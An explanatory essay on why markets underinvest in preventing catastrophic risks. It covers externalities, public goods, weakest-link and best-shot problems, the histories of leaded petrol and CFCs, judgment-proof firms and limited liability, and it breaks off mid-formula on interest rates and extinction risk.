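# Market failure and dangerous technology: why markets produce catastrophic risks that no single actor has reason to prevent

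## What does it mean for a market to fail to prevent a catastrophe?

A market failure occurs when people and firms, each pursuing their own advantage through voluntary trade, end up with a result that some other arrangement could improve on for all of them. Pollution is the textbook case. The idea also applies to catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a global scale. The extreme form is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Leaded petrol and the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer were profitable for their makers but did damage across the world. Nuclear power, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) have raised fears of worse harm. In each case, economists try to explain why a company that is neither ignorant nor malicious would still spend less on preventing harm than everyone together would want it to spend.

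### Externalities, public goods and free riding

The standard answer starts with the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920) that industrialists are generally interested "not in the social, but only in the private, net product" of their operations. The private net product is what an investment returns to the investor. The social net product is what it returns to everybody, minus bystanders' losses. Self-interested investors put money in the right places only when the two are equal. The encyclopedia article *Pigovian tax* retells one of Pigou's cases, in which a contractor builds a factory in a crowded neighbourhood and the neighbours lose daylight and health and put up with congestion, without compensation.

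Economists now call such an effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who take no part in it and is not reflected in the price. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* traces the word to Alfred Marshall's "external economies" and explains that Pigou built on Marshall's work. Internalising an externality means making the actor bear the cost, and so take it into account.

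The companion idea is the public good, which Paul Samuelson put into mathematical form in a 1954 article. A public good, such as national defence, benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. (Samuelson emphasised shared use; the textbook condition that nobody can be excluded owes more to Richard Musgrave.) When people buy bread, each compares the price with his own benefit, and the market can supply the right amount. The right amount of defence is reached when the benefits of the last unit, added up over every citizen, equal its cost. Samuelson saw that no market would provide that amount, because each citizen does best by free riding, which means pretending to want less defence than he does and leaving others to pay for something he will benefit from anyway.

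Protection against a global catastrophe fits the definition well. A safer laboratory protects people who never bought anything from its owner, and the owner has no way to charge them. The arithmetic is the same whether we treat the risk as a harmful externality or the safety as an undersupplied public good.

### What a developer pays for and what everyone would pay for

Let p(x) be the chance of a catastrophe after a developer has spent x dollars on precaution. Let D be the loss that the developer itself would suffer, and L the loss to everyone, the developer included. A developer that cares only about its own money adds precaution until the last dollar saves it one dollar of expected loss:

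−p′(x) × D = 1

Society as a whole would go on until the last dollar saves one dollar of everyone's expected loss:

−p′(x) × L = 1

The two lines have the same precautions at the same prices and differ only in the loss. The economist Hal Varian derived the same pair of conditions in *System Reliability and Free Riding* for a smaller problem, the reliability of computer systems that several people maintain.

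A hypothetical project shows how far a developer's interest can differ from society's. The project would earn its developer $10bn and give its users $20bn of benefit beyond what they pay. It would also carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing the world $50tn, a little under half of what the world produces in a year. The developer could lose at most $500bn of that, because that is all the company is worth.

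The developer's expected loss is one thousandth of $500bn, or $0.5bn, so the project is worth $9.5bn to it. The world's expected loss is one thousandth of $50tn, or $50bn. The benefits are only $30bn, so the project is worth minus $20bn to society. A precaution costing $1bn that halved the risk would cut the developer's expected loss by $0.25bn and society's by $25bn.

| Choice | Worth to the developer | Worth to society |
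|---|---|---|
| Project without the precaution | 10 − 0.5 = $9.5bn | 30 − 50 = −$20bn |
| Project with the precaution | 10 − 1 − 0.25 = $8.75bn | 30 − 1 − 25 = $4bn |
| No project | 0 | 0 |

The developer skips the precaution because it would cost $1bn and save the developer only $250m. With the precaution, the project would have had a net benefit to society of $4bn. The developer therefore prefers the option that is worst for society. Its managers need not have misjudged the risk, since they used the same 1 in 1,000 probability as everyone else.

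The developer would buy the precaution only if it stood to lose $2tn in a catastrophe, four times its actual maximum. Without any precaution, the project stops being worth the risk to society once the chance of catastrophe passes about 1 in 1,700, but it remains worth the risk to the developer until the chance reaches 1 in 50. Between those odds, the developer goes ahead because it expects a profit, even though the world as a whole can expect a loss.

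Precaution usually comes in degrees, so the two conditions determine how much of it is worth buying. If each additional $1bn halved the remaining risk, society would want to spend about $5.1bn, reducing the risk to roughly 1 in 35,000. The developer would still spend nothing, because even its first dollar would save it only about 35 cents.

A developer ignores gains to others as well as losses, so it leaves out both the users' $20bn gain and the $50tn loss. For a technology with little risk, this leads to too little development. The argument therefore counts against a new technology only where the harm that others might suffer, multiplied by its probability, outweighs the benefits they would enjoy.

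In principle, the people at risk should be willing to pay the developer to be careful, because the precaution would save them nearly $25bn, about $3 for each of eight billion people, and cost them about 12 cents each. But any one person's 12 cents changes nothing, and anyone who doesn't pay gets the same protection as those who do. Organising the collection would also cost far more than 12 cents per person.

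### Across borders and across generations

Governments exist partly to solve this problem by taxing everyone and buying the public good. That can work within one country, but global risks are harder because each government counts mainly the losses of its own citizens. In the example, a country that would bear one hundredth of the damage would save $0.25bn from the precaution, the same as the developer, and would have as little reason to pay for it. A country that would bear a quarter of the damage would save $6.25bn and should insist on the precaution. Even so, if each further $1bn halved the risk, that country would spend only about $3.1bn, while the best amount for the world as a whole would be about $5.1bn.

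The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that reducing existential risk is a global public good, and that even a large nation that supplies it captures only a small part of the value. The good is also "pan-generational", meaning that most of the people who would benefit have not been born. Even a world government, which would take in the benefits to every country, might therefore do too little, because it would answer only to the living. Future people would gladly pay enormous sums for a little more care on their behalf, but they have no way to pay the people alive today.

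Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, made a similar case in his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He expressed the gap as an inequality between the social and private benefits of one more unit of prevention, and noted that the unborn cannot vote, bargain, insure themselves or sue to close it. Leigh said that the argument about future generations depends on the moral premise that the lives of people who do not yet exist count for something. Someone who rejects that premise can still accept the argument about borders, because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

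Avoiding death in a catastrophe is a public good on almost anyone's values, but a particular restriction on a laboratory or an AI company is one only if it lowers the risk, which people may reasonably dispute. Jonathan Anomaly (2009) made a related objection in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, a book on global public goods by the economist Scott Barrett. Anomaly complained that Barrett stretched the concept when he applied it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. The framework is appealing, Anomaly wrote, because it deals with outcomes that everyone can recognise as good whatever their morals, but Barrett had relied on a few pessimistic forecasts instead.

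### Three ways in which efforts combine

How much damage free riding does depends on how individual efforts combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) observed that economists had assumed efforts simply add together. He added two other rules, under which everyone's protection equals either the smallest individual contribution or the largest. Barrett applied the same three rules to states. Varian illustrated them with a city under attack, whose safety may depend on the total work that goes into a wall, on the wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls.

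Damage to the ozone layer is a total-effort problem. It depended on the world's combined emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), so a single producer's restraint made little difference. In Varian's model of total effort, the actor who gets the most protection per unit of cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. To put numbers to it, suppose that ten actors each value safety at 1, that a unit of effort costs any of them 0.1, and that the chance of failure after a total effort X is e^−X. Left to themselves, they stop when the chance of failure is 10%. The best level for the ten together is 1%. With a hundred actors the best level falls to 0.1%, while the level they actually reach stays at 10%. (That a single actor pays for everything follows from Varian's assumption of a constant cost per unit of effort. If costs rise with effort, several may contribute, though still too little.)

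Guarding material for nuclear bombs is a different problem, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded store. In this weakest-link problem, nobody can free ride on a neighbour's better locks. If the ten actors in the same example are all alike, the best they can do separately is also the best they could do together, a 10% chance of failure. They may not get there, because guarding one's own store is wasted money if the others guard nothing, so general neglect can also persist. Actors are also seldom alike. If effort costs one of the ten 0.5 instead of 0.1, that actor will stop at a 50% chance of failure, and all ten will face that chance. Together they would choose 14%, so the other nine have a good reason to help the tenth pay. Smallpox eradication was also a weakest-link problem. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The Resources commentary *Why we need to focus on global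 public goods* notes that the country then still had a government able to help, and expresses doubt that the world could repeat the feat with Somalia as a failed state.

Best-shot problems need only one success. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, put the technical problem of controlling a superhuman AI system in this class, along with asteroid deflection, because a working method could serve everyone once somebody had found it. According to the commentary in Resources, some country would surely pay to deflect an asteroid headed for Earth, since that country's own survival would be worth the whole expense. But Hirshleifer found that free riding is worse under the best-shot rule than under simple addition. Anomaly's review suggests how both can be right. A state that gains more than the cost has reason to act alone, but it would still prefer that another capable state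 did so. If the impact date is known, somebody will probably give in and pay. When the size and date of a danger are unknown, states can more easily put off paying for research on it.

Laboratory evidence supports the ordering. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) argued from theory that free riding should be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. They also remarked that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. This is somewhat reassuring, but players in an experiment are very different from companies with shareholders.

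One technology can fall under several rules. One good laboratory may be enough to find a way to control a powerful AI system, but the method protects the world only if every frontier developer (a company building the most capable AI systems of its time) uses it. Barrett puts goods that states supply by not doing something, such as not testing nuclear weapons, in a separate class called mutual restraint. AI Impacts argued that this class includes avoiding the grab for advantage that drives a race to superhuman AI. Its analysis assumed that governments would lead the development, but companies have led it so far. Restraint is difficult for both because, as Bostrom wrote, a single defector could cancel the benefits of everyone else's restraint.

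### Accident, misuse and many small contributions

A company's incentives also depend on how the harm comes about. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. A similar division into accidents, misuse and harm from many small contributions also works for other technologies, although the last category only loosely matches the Report's systemic risks, which cover effects on jobs and human autonomy.

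In an accident, something the company built or ran fails. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) separates the victims into customers and bystanders. Customers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safer one, which gives the company some reason to make it safer, but customers often cannot judge. Better information could help them, but it does nothing for a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, because the pedestrian is not the buyer.

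In cases of misuse, the harm comes from someone else's decision to abuse a company's technology. The same paper gives the example of facial recognition. A company may sincerely want nobody to abuse its system, but still find that safeguards cost more than they bring in if no court will hold it liable and no rule forbids the abuse. The right preventive measure depends on how the harm comes about. The Australian Treasury lecture lists three possible sources of an engineered pandemic: a laboratory leak, a state weapons programme and a terrorist attack. Stricter laboratory practice helps against leaks. Screening synthetic DNA orders may stop a terrorist, but a government with its own laboratories can get round the screening.

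Harm from many small contributions has no single culprit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how cheap machine-written falsehoods pollute the information everyone shares, so that readers spend time and money checking what they read and repairing decisions they based on errors. Each false page does almost no harm, and nobody can confidently trace a particular bad decision to a particular page, so the victims have no one to sue. Any one producer who stopped would make little difference.

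Bengio and colleagues treat market failure as one of the obstacles to managing AI risk. They begin with the mismatch between what is profitable for developers and what is good for society. Much of the harm is diffuse, arrives late and is hard to trace to its source, so whoever caused it faces less pressure. They give the example of AI-generated intimate imagery, where the person in the picture is usually neither the developer nor the customer. They add that competition creates a trade-off between speed and safety.

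The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, compared the externalities of AI to pollution and tobacco and was more open about the limits of the evidence. Economic theory and studies of other industries suggest that competing firms underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little and a product gains value as more people use it. AI has these features, but direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking. The report also noted that a dangerous release can damage a company's reputation and its users' trust, which gives companies a reason to be careful. This discourages visible failures that can be tied to the company, but does little to prevent harm that nobody can trace.

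The fear of losing customers does not help prevent a catastrophe that would leave no customers alive. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant described the incentives of AI developers as "privatized profits but socialized harms", in which developers make trillions of dollars if the technology works and are liable to no one if it ends in extinction. The same participant pointed out that any one company's recklessness also threatens the employees of all the others.

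## How were earlier dangerous products adopted, and what stopped them?

Leaded petrol and CFCs make good tests of the theory because both stories are nearly complete. Companies profited from the products for decades and then gave them up, and historians have since read some of the internal papers. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), played a large part in developing both. But the makers' knowledge at the start was very different. People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous, while CFCs replaced refrigerants that were killing people in their homes.

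### Why petrol had lead in it

An engine knocks when some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment, which wastes power and limits how far the engine can compress the fuel. GM's researchers began looking for a cure in 1916 and had found several by December 1921, when they discovered that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead would treat a gallon of petrol for about a cent. *Ethyl* (Kovarik 2005), a history based on company and government archives, showed that lead was neither the only cure nor technically the best. Adding 10–20% ordinary alcohol worked just as well, and according to a US government report of 1925, two dozen other industrial countries did so routinely.

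Alcohol, however, was an unpatentable substance that anyone could distil. GM held a patent on the use of tetraethyl lead in fuel, and Standard Oil of New Jersey held one on a way of making it. In 1924 the two companies formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it, in partnership with DuPont, a chemical company that owned part of GM. The year before, Midgley had calculated that lead could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36m a year.

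It is hard to tell how much the patents mattered. Kovarik's documents show that the partners wanted profit and were in a hurry (DuPont's Irénée du Pont wrote that every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors), but lead was also cheap. As late as 1985, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues), the US Environmental Protection Agency's official analysis, found that every alternative cost refiners more at the margin. Even a company without a patent would therefore have had some reason to choose lead, because the price of gasoline did not include the damage lead caused.

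The partners knew that leaded petrol might be dangerous, because scientists from MIT, Harvard and Yale had privately warned Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering. In 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether it might endanger the public. Midgley replied, two months before sales began, that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

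### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

Making the additive exposed workers to concentrated lead vapour. Seven men died at the GM and DuPont plants between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, and hardly anyone outside the partnership noticed. In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent, and five of them died within a week. Counts of the dead vary, even within Kovarik's article. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. The companies publicly blamed careless workers, but later made the factories safer.

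They did much less about the exhaust. The theory predicts this difference, because anyone could trace a refinery worker's death to his employer, while lead dust in a city street came from thousands of cars and took years to do its damage. In a speech in April 1925, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had refused GM's offer to fund his research on the additive, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognized the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reproduces part of the speech.

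The Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. The organisers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have safer additives, but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's remit. The meeting was meant to last four or five days and ended after one. Kettering told the delegates that the alternatives could not treat most of the country's petrol. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the lead additive a "gift from heaven" that the industry should not give up over a possible hazard. Four months later, Howard wrote privately to Kettering that blends with benzene were at least as good as leaded petrol.

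A committee of six medical experts then had about seven months to study the question. It examined a small number of garage and filling-station workers whose exposure had been short, and relied on an Ethyl laboratory test suggesting that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might show otherwise, and asked for the research to continue. The government did not follow this up, and by the 1930s about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

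### Who paid for the research

Knowledge of a widespread, slow harm is a public good, so few people have much reason to pay for it. For forty years, the main group with a private reason to fund research on lead was the industry that sold it, which also had a financial interest in the results. The industry paid Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who ran a university laboratory named after Kettering. Kehoe held that lead was naturally present in the body and did not harm adults at levels below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. By 1985 the US health authorities considered 25 micrograms too much for a child, and they soon lowered the figure to 10.

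The challenge came from an outsider, the Caltech geochemist Clair Patterson. He was trying to date the Earth from the lead in meteorites and found that lead from the surroundings contaminated all his samples. After building a clean enough laboratory, he could see that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he wrote that the northern hemisphere's atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the article before publication, called Patterson "woefully ignorant". Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but he found other backers, and samples of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed his result.

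### The American phase-out

Patterson's findings helped end leaded petrol, but so did a change in GM's commercial interests. GM had brought lead into petrol, but it and Standard Oil sold Ethyl in 1962. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then required car makers to cut three other exhaust pollutants by 90%. GM preferred to do this with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so it now needed unleaded petrol to sell cars.

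The EPA also had a health case for limiting lead, and it proposed a limit in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the agency read the Act as not requiring irrefutable evidence of harm. Ethyl sued when the rules came out and won before a panel in 1974, but the full court reversed the decision in 1976 and held that the law was meant to be precautionary. The ruling shifted the burden of proof. Until then it had lain with the people breathing the lead, so the industry lost nothing by delaying.

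The largest single cut came in 1985, when the EPA lowered the limit from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per leaded gallon from the following January. Schwartz and colleagues estimated the effects for 1986, in 1983 dollars (the items differ slightly from the total because of rounding):

| Effect of the 0.10-gram limit in 1986 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of refining | −608 |
| Lower blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |
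| Savings on vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Savings on children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
| Less damage from other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Savings on fuel | 187 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |

Most of the total benefit comes from the roughly 5,000 deaths a year that the rule was expected to prevent among middle-aged white men, valued at $1m each. The evidence for this effect was so new that the EPA declined to rely on it. Without it, the benefits were still about three times the cost, even though the estimate for children left out any lasting harm that treatment and teaching could not repair.

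The market for leaded petrol failed partly because bystanders bore some of the cost and partly because buyers did not know how much it cost them. Lead corroded exhausts and spark plugs, and removing it saved more on repairs alone than the whole cost of refining petrol without it. By the 1980s, leaded petrol was therefore a bad deal even for many of the drivers who bought it. They saw the lower price at the pump but probably did not connect it with the later repair bill. Some also passed costs on to others. The EPA (1985) said that 16% of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which disabled their pollution controls.

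The EPA planned to let refiners who cut lead early save their unused allowance or sell it to others. Schwartz and colleagues expected this to reduce the cost by about $200m over three years. Tradable allowances put a price on pollution, much like a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm done to others.

The average blood lead level of American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Ethyl and its owners had made the largest profits from leaded petrol, and motorists had enjoyed cheap high-octane fuel, but children had suffered most of the harm, which damaged their health and intelligence.

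### The rest of the world

In 2002 leaded petrol was still on sale in 117 countries, according to *The Fuels Campaign*, an account by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) of its work with governments and companies to end its use. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021, though some propeller aircraft still burn leaded fuel. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimated that a world without leaded petrol avoids more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45tn every year. These figures, from a 2011 study that UNEP commissioned, describe one year of harm under worldwide use, not the total for the century or the effect of Algeria's decision. If they are even roughly right, leaded petrol did damage on the scale of a global catastrophe, spread over decades.

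Leaded gasoline remained in use somewhere in the world for 35 years after the American cut. Free riding between countries cannot explain the delay, because a country could have benefited from switching alone. Much of the lead from its cars reached its own people, and the World Bank estimated in 1996 that the health care savings alone were worth more than ten times the cost of switching. Many governments lacked the information, the refinery equipment or the political will to switch.

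### CFCs: a safe product with an unknown cost

CFCs began as a safety improvement. According to a Duke University timeline, several people had died in bed from leaks of earlier, toxic refrigerants. DuPont's Freon, the best-known brand of CFC, was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs benefited refrigerator owners as well as manufacturers, and for forty years nobody had reason to think they harmed anyone.

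In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine. The chlorine breaks down ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The thinner ozone layer then lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground.

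DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) reconstructed its response to concerns about ozone depletion, with help from company officials. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and joined other companies in putting $3–5m into such research. It also asked Congress to wait two or three years, and a spokesman warned that CFCs supported $8bn of economic activity and 200,000 jobs. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's hostile account, quotes the company as insisting in 1979 that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion.

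Consumers were the first to act on CFCs. In 1975 the household-goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would drop them from its spray cans, and other companies followed. The US government then banned most such uses, but European governments did not. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American makers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because the US acted alone. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the reduction in spray cans. This was an example of the total-effort problem, since one country's restraint did not keep the world's emissions down for long.

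### Why DuPont changed its mind

In the early 1980s the danger seemed to recede. Scientific estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell to 2–4%, the Reagan administration showed little interest in more rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986. In March 1988, less than a week after an expert panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

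DuPont said that it had followed the science. The speed of its 1988 decision supports this, and one of its scientists had sat on the panel. But the company had changed course in 1986, when researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine caused the ozone hole. Its own calculations that year did show that growing production would thin the ozone layer under almost any assumptions, but DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten.

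Expected regulation fits the timing better. The environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division and the head of the industry's lobby group both believed that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted. A purely American rule would have repeated the experience with spray cans. A treaty could serve as a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor equally, so that none loses its relative position by obeying it. DuPont's support depended on assurances that European producers would not gain an advantage.

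DuPont also stood to profit from replacing CFCs. Profits on CFCs had been thin since demand for sprays fell, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies had the skill to make them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager who said his industry made its money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to Smith (1998) in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, so their expiry can hardly explain a change in 1986, as some observers have suggested it does.

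DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but shelved them because no customer would pay more while ordinary CFCs remained legal, so profit alone does not explain the change either. The ozone hole made regulation likely, and the prospect of regulation made substitutes worth developing. The three explanations are therefore mostly steps in one process. DuPont gained less than it had hoped, because Congress taxed the windfall on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning.

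### How the Montreal Protocol kept countries in

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In London in 1990, they changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000. Under an ordinary environmental treaty, each country could have stayed out and still benefited from the others' cuts. The Protocol reduced the temptation to do this in two ways.

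The Montreal Protocol's trade rules required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. The rules also provided for bans on importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members could exempt a non-member that showed it was obeying the treaty's limits.

Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a country 10, and that its own reduction would bring it only 2 in ozone protection. Without trade rules, it stays out of the treaty whatever other countries do. Now suppose that staying out would also cost it 20 in lost trade if every other country were a member, and proportionately less if fewer were. It will join once members make up more than 40% of its trade, because at 40% the trade it keeps by joining is worth 8, which together with the 2 in ozone protection equals the cost of giving up CFCs.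 Each new member raises the cost of staying out for the rest, but if too few countries join at the start, the others would still lose by joining.

The second measure was financial help for poorer countries. They pointed out that rich countries used more than 80% of the CFCs, and poorer countries' own use was growing fast enough to undo the treaty. The Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in London the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help pay for the switch. But the rich countries refused to make their companies license the new technology, so DuPont and its peers kept that advantage, and small producers in poorer countries lost the most. Every UN member has since ratified the Protocol.

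Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, used a model of atmospheric chemistry and circulation to simulate a world in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production had grown by 3% a year. In that world, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then almost vanishes within five years. By 2060, sunburning radiation in summer more than doubles at the latitudes of Europe and the United States.

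The simulation probably overstates what the treaty achieved. Growth of 3% a year would have multiplied production tenfold between 1987 and 2065, and governments and consumers would very likely have reacted to that. Several governments had acted before the treaty. But national action had already failed once to hold down world production, so the treaty probably prevented a large part of the damage.

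### What made these dangers easier to stop

CFCs were an unusually favourable case. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated production, and they already knew of possible substitutes. CFCs also accounted for only a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so buyers barely noticed the change. For such reasons, Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the same approach would work for climate change, where the costs of action fall heavily on particular industries. Lead had fewer of these advantages and took much longer to phase out.

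Both harms were also gradual and measurable. Researchers could track lead in children's blood and chlorine in the stratosphere, and show companies and courts a trend. Much of the damage had not yet happened when governments acted, and exposure fell once emissions did. Luck also played a part, since no model had predicted the ozone hole, and it happened to appear over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives.

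Governments took 13 years to get from the ozone hypothesis to a treaty, and the United States took about 50 to get from the first warnings about leaded petrol to its first limits. An engineered virus could spread around the world in months, so a government that waited for the kind of evidence that settled these two cases would have it only after people had died.

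## If a catastrophe would ruin the developer too, why is it not careful enough?

The makers of leaded petrol could expect to outlive the damage it did to other people. If a technology killed everyone, its developers would die too and their shares would be worth nothing. This gives them a strong reason to be careful, but even a single developer with no rivals to hurry it might not be careful enough.

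### A real stake, but a small one

Suppose that a catastrophe in the project described earlier would kill everyone. A founder who owns a fifth of the company would in effect pay $200m towards the $1bn precaution that halves the 1 in 1,000 risk, to reduce her own chance of dying by 1 in 2,000. That would be worthwhile for her only if she valued her life at more than $400bn. If she cared about a hundred relatives and friends as much as herself, she would still have to value each life at about $4bn. But if all eight billion people shared the cost, the precaution would be worth buying as long as they valued their lives at more than $250 each.

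The founder's own stake matters more when the risk is larger. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10 and she valued each of the same lives at about $40m, halving that chance would be worth $200m to her, and a billionaire might well pay that. Fear of death therefore gives some protection against gambles that the owners recognise as reckless, but very little against a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is still far too high for everyone else.

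### Why damages do not deter

Most catastrophes would leave survivors, who could sue. If courts made the developer pay for all the harm it caused, it would choose the right precautions. But a court cannot collect money that the company does not have, so damages beyond what the company can pay do not deter it. A company that could not pay in full is called judgment-proof. As Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 just like one that would cost him $30,000, since he loses everything either way. Similarly, an electricity company with $100m may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

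Shavell's model has the same form as the two conditions given earlier for a developer and for society, and the most an injurer can lose is his assets. An injurer who must pay for any accident he causes takes no care if his assets fall below a certain level. Above that level, he takes more care the more he has to lose.

Whether a company takes enough care can depend on which liability rule courts apply. Suppose an accident would do $1bn of harm, and spending $15m on safety would lower its probability from 10% to 5%. The spending is worthwhile because it prevents $50m of expected harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the accidents it causes however careful it was. If it has only $200m, the spending saves it 5% of $200m, or $10m, so it does not spend the $15m. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing, so the same spending saves it 10% of $200m, or $20m,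 and it takes care. A company with less than $150m would neglect safety under either rule.

A negligence rule only partly solves the problem, because courts have to know what proper care is, which is difficult for a new technology. A careful company would also owe nothing for the accidents that still happened, so it might build a plant that was not worth the risk even with good precautions. Shavell assumed that taking care requires effort rather than money, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the comparison between negligence and strict liability depends on this assumption.

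Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to insure. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. The law could force him to insure, but this might make him less careful if the insurer could not observe his behaviour. Shavell described an electricity company with $200m that must buy a $1bn policy. With its own money no longer at stake, it might cut inspections and staff training.

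Many victims of a global catastrophe could not make a legal claim. They would include future people and foreigners who might not find a court that would hear them and could enforce its judgment, and after an extinction there would be no courts at all.

### Gambling under limited liability

Limited liability protects shareholders even when they are rich enough to pay the company's debts. They can lose what they invested, but they do not have to cover the remaining debts themselves. Because they keep all the gains from a risky plan and bear only part of the losses, the plan becomes more attractive to them.

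Suppose a company worth $10bn has two plans. The cautious plan is certain to earn $1bn. The risky plan has a 90% chance of earning $3bn and a 10% chance of causing $50bn of damage and bankrupting the company. On average, the shareholders gain $2.7bn from the risky plan and lose $1bn, so they prefer its net $1.7bn to the certain $1bn. Once we count all the damage, the risky plan loses $2.3bn on average. The shareholders would choose the cautious plan only if their company were worth more than $17bn.

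A company's owners are most tempted to gamble when it is close to failure. If the cautious plan leads to certain bankruptcy, shareholders lose nothing by backing a plan with a one in ten chance of success, whatever damage it does if it fails. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380bn on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. It argues that they risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. The companies are very rich and have a lot to lose, so they may not be gambling now, but their owners would have less reason for caution if the profits did not arrive.

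Some owners and managers have reasons to be more careful. A manager whose career and savings depend on one company may be more cautious than shareholders with small stakes in many. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose on nearly all of them in a global catastrophe, so it should want more safety than a founder whose whole fortune is in the developer. But the fund would still have no financial reason to count the losses of people whose money it does not manage.

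### Nobody can collect on the end of the world

Financial markets often penalise a dangerous company before anything goes wrong. Insurers charge it more, lenders demand higher interest and speculators bet that its shares will fall. These penalties don't work for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive an insurance claim. A speculator who correctly predicted extinction could not spend the winnings, so speculators have little reason to pay for research that would improve the prediction.

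A pessimist can get round this by taking money now and promising to pay back more later if the world still exists. This is a loan, which is why some economists have looked for signs of extinction risk in interest rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the idea in an online post and later developed it into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In the standard model of saving, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

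r = ρ + δ + γg

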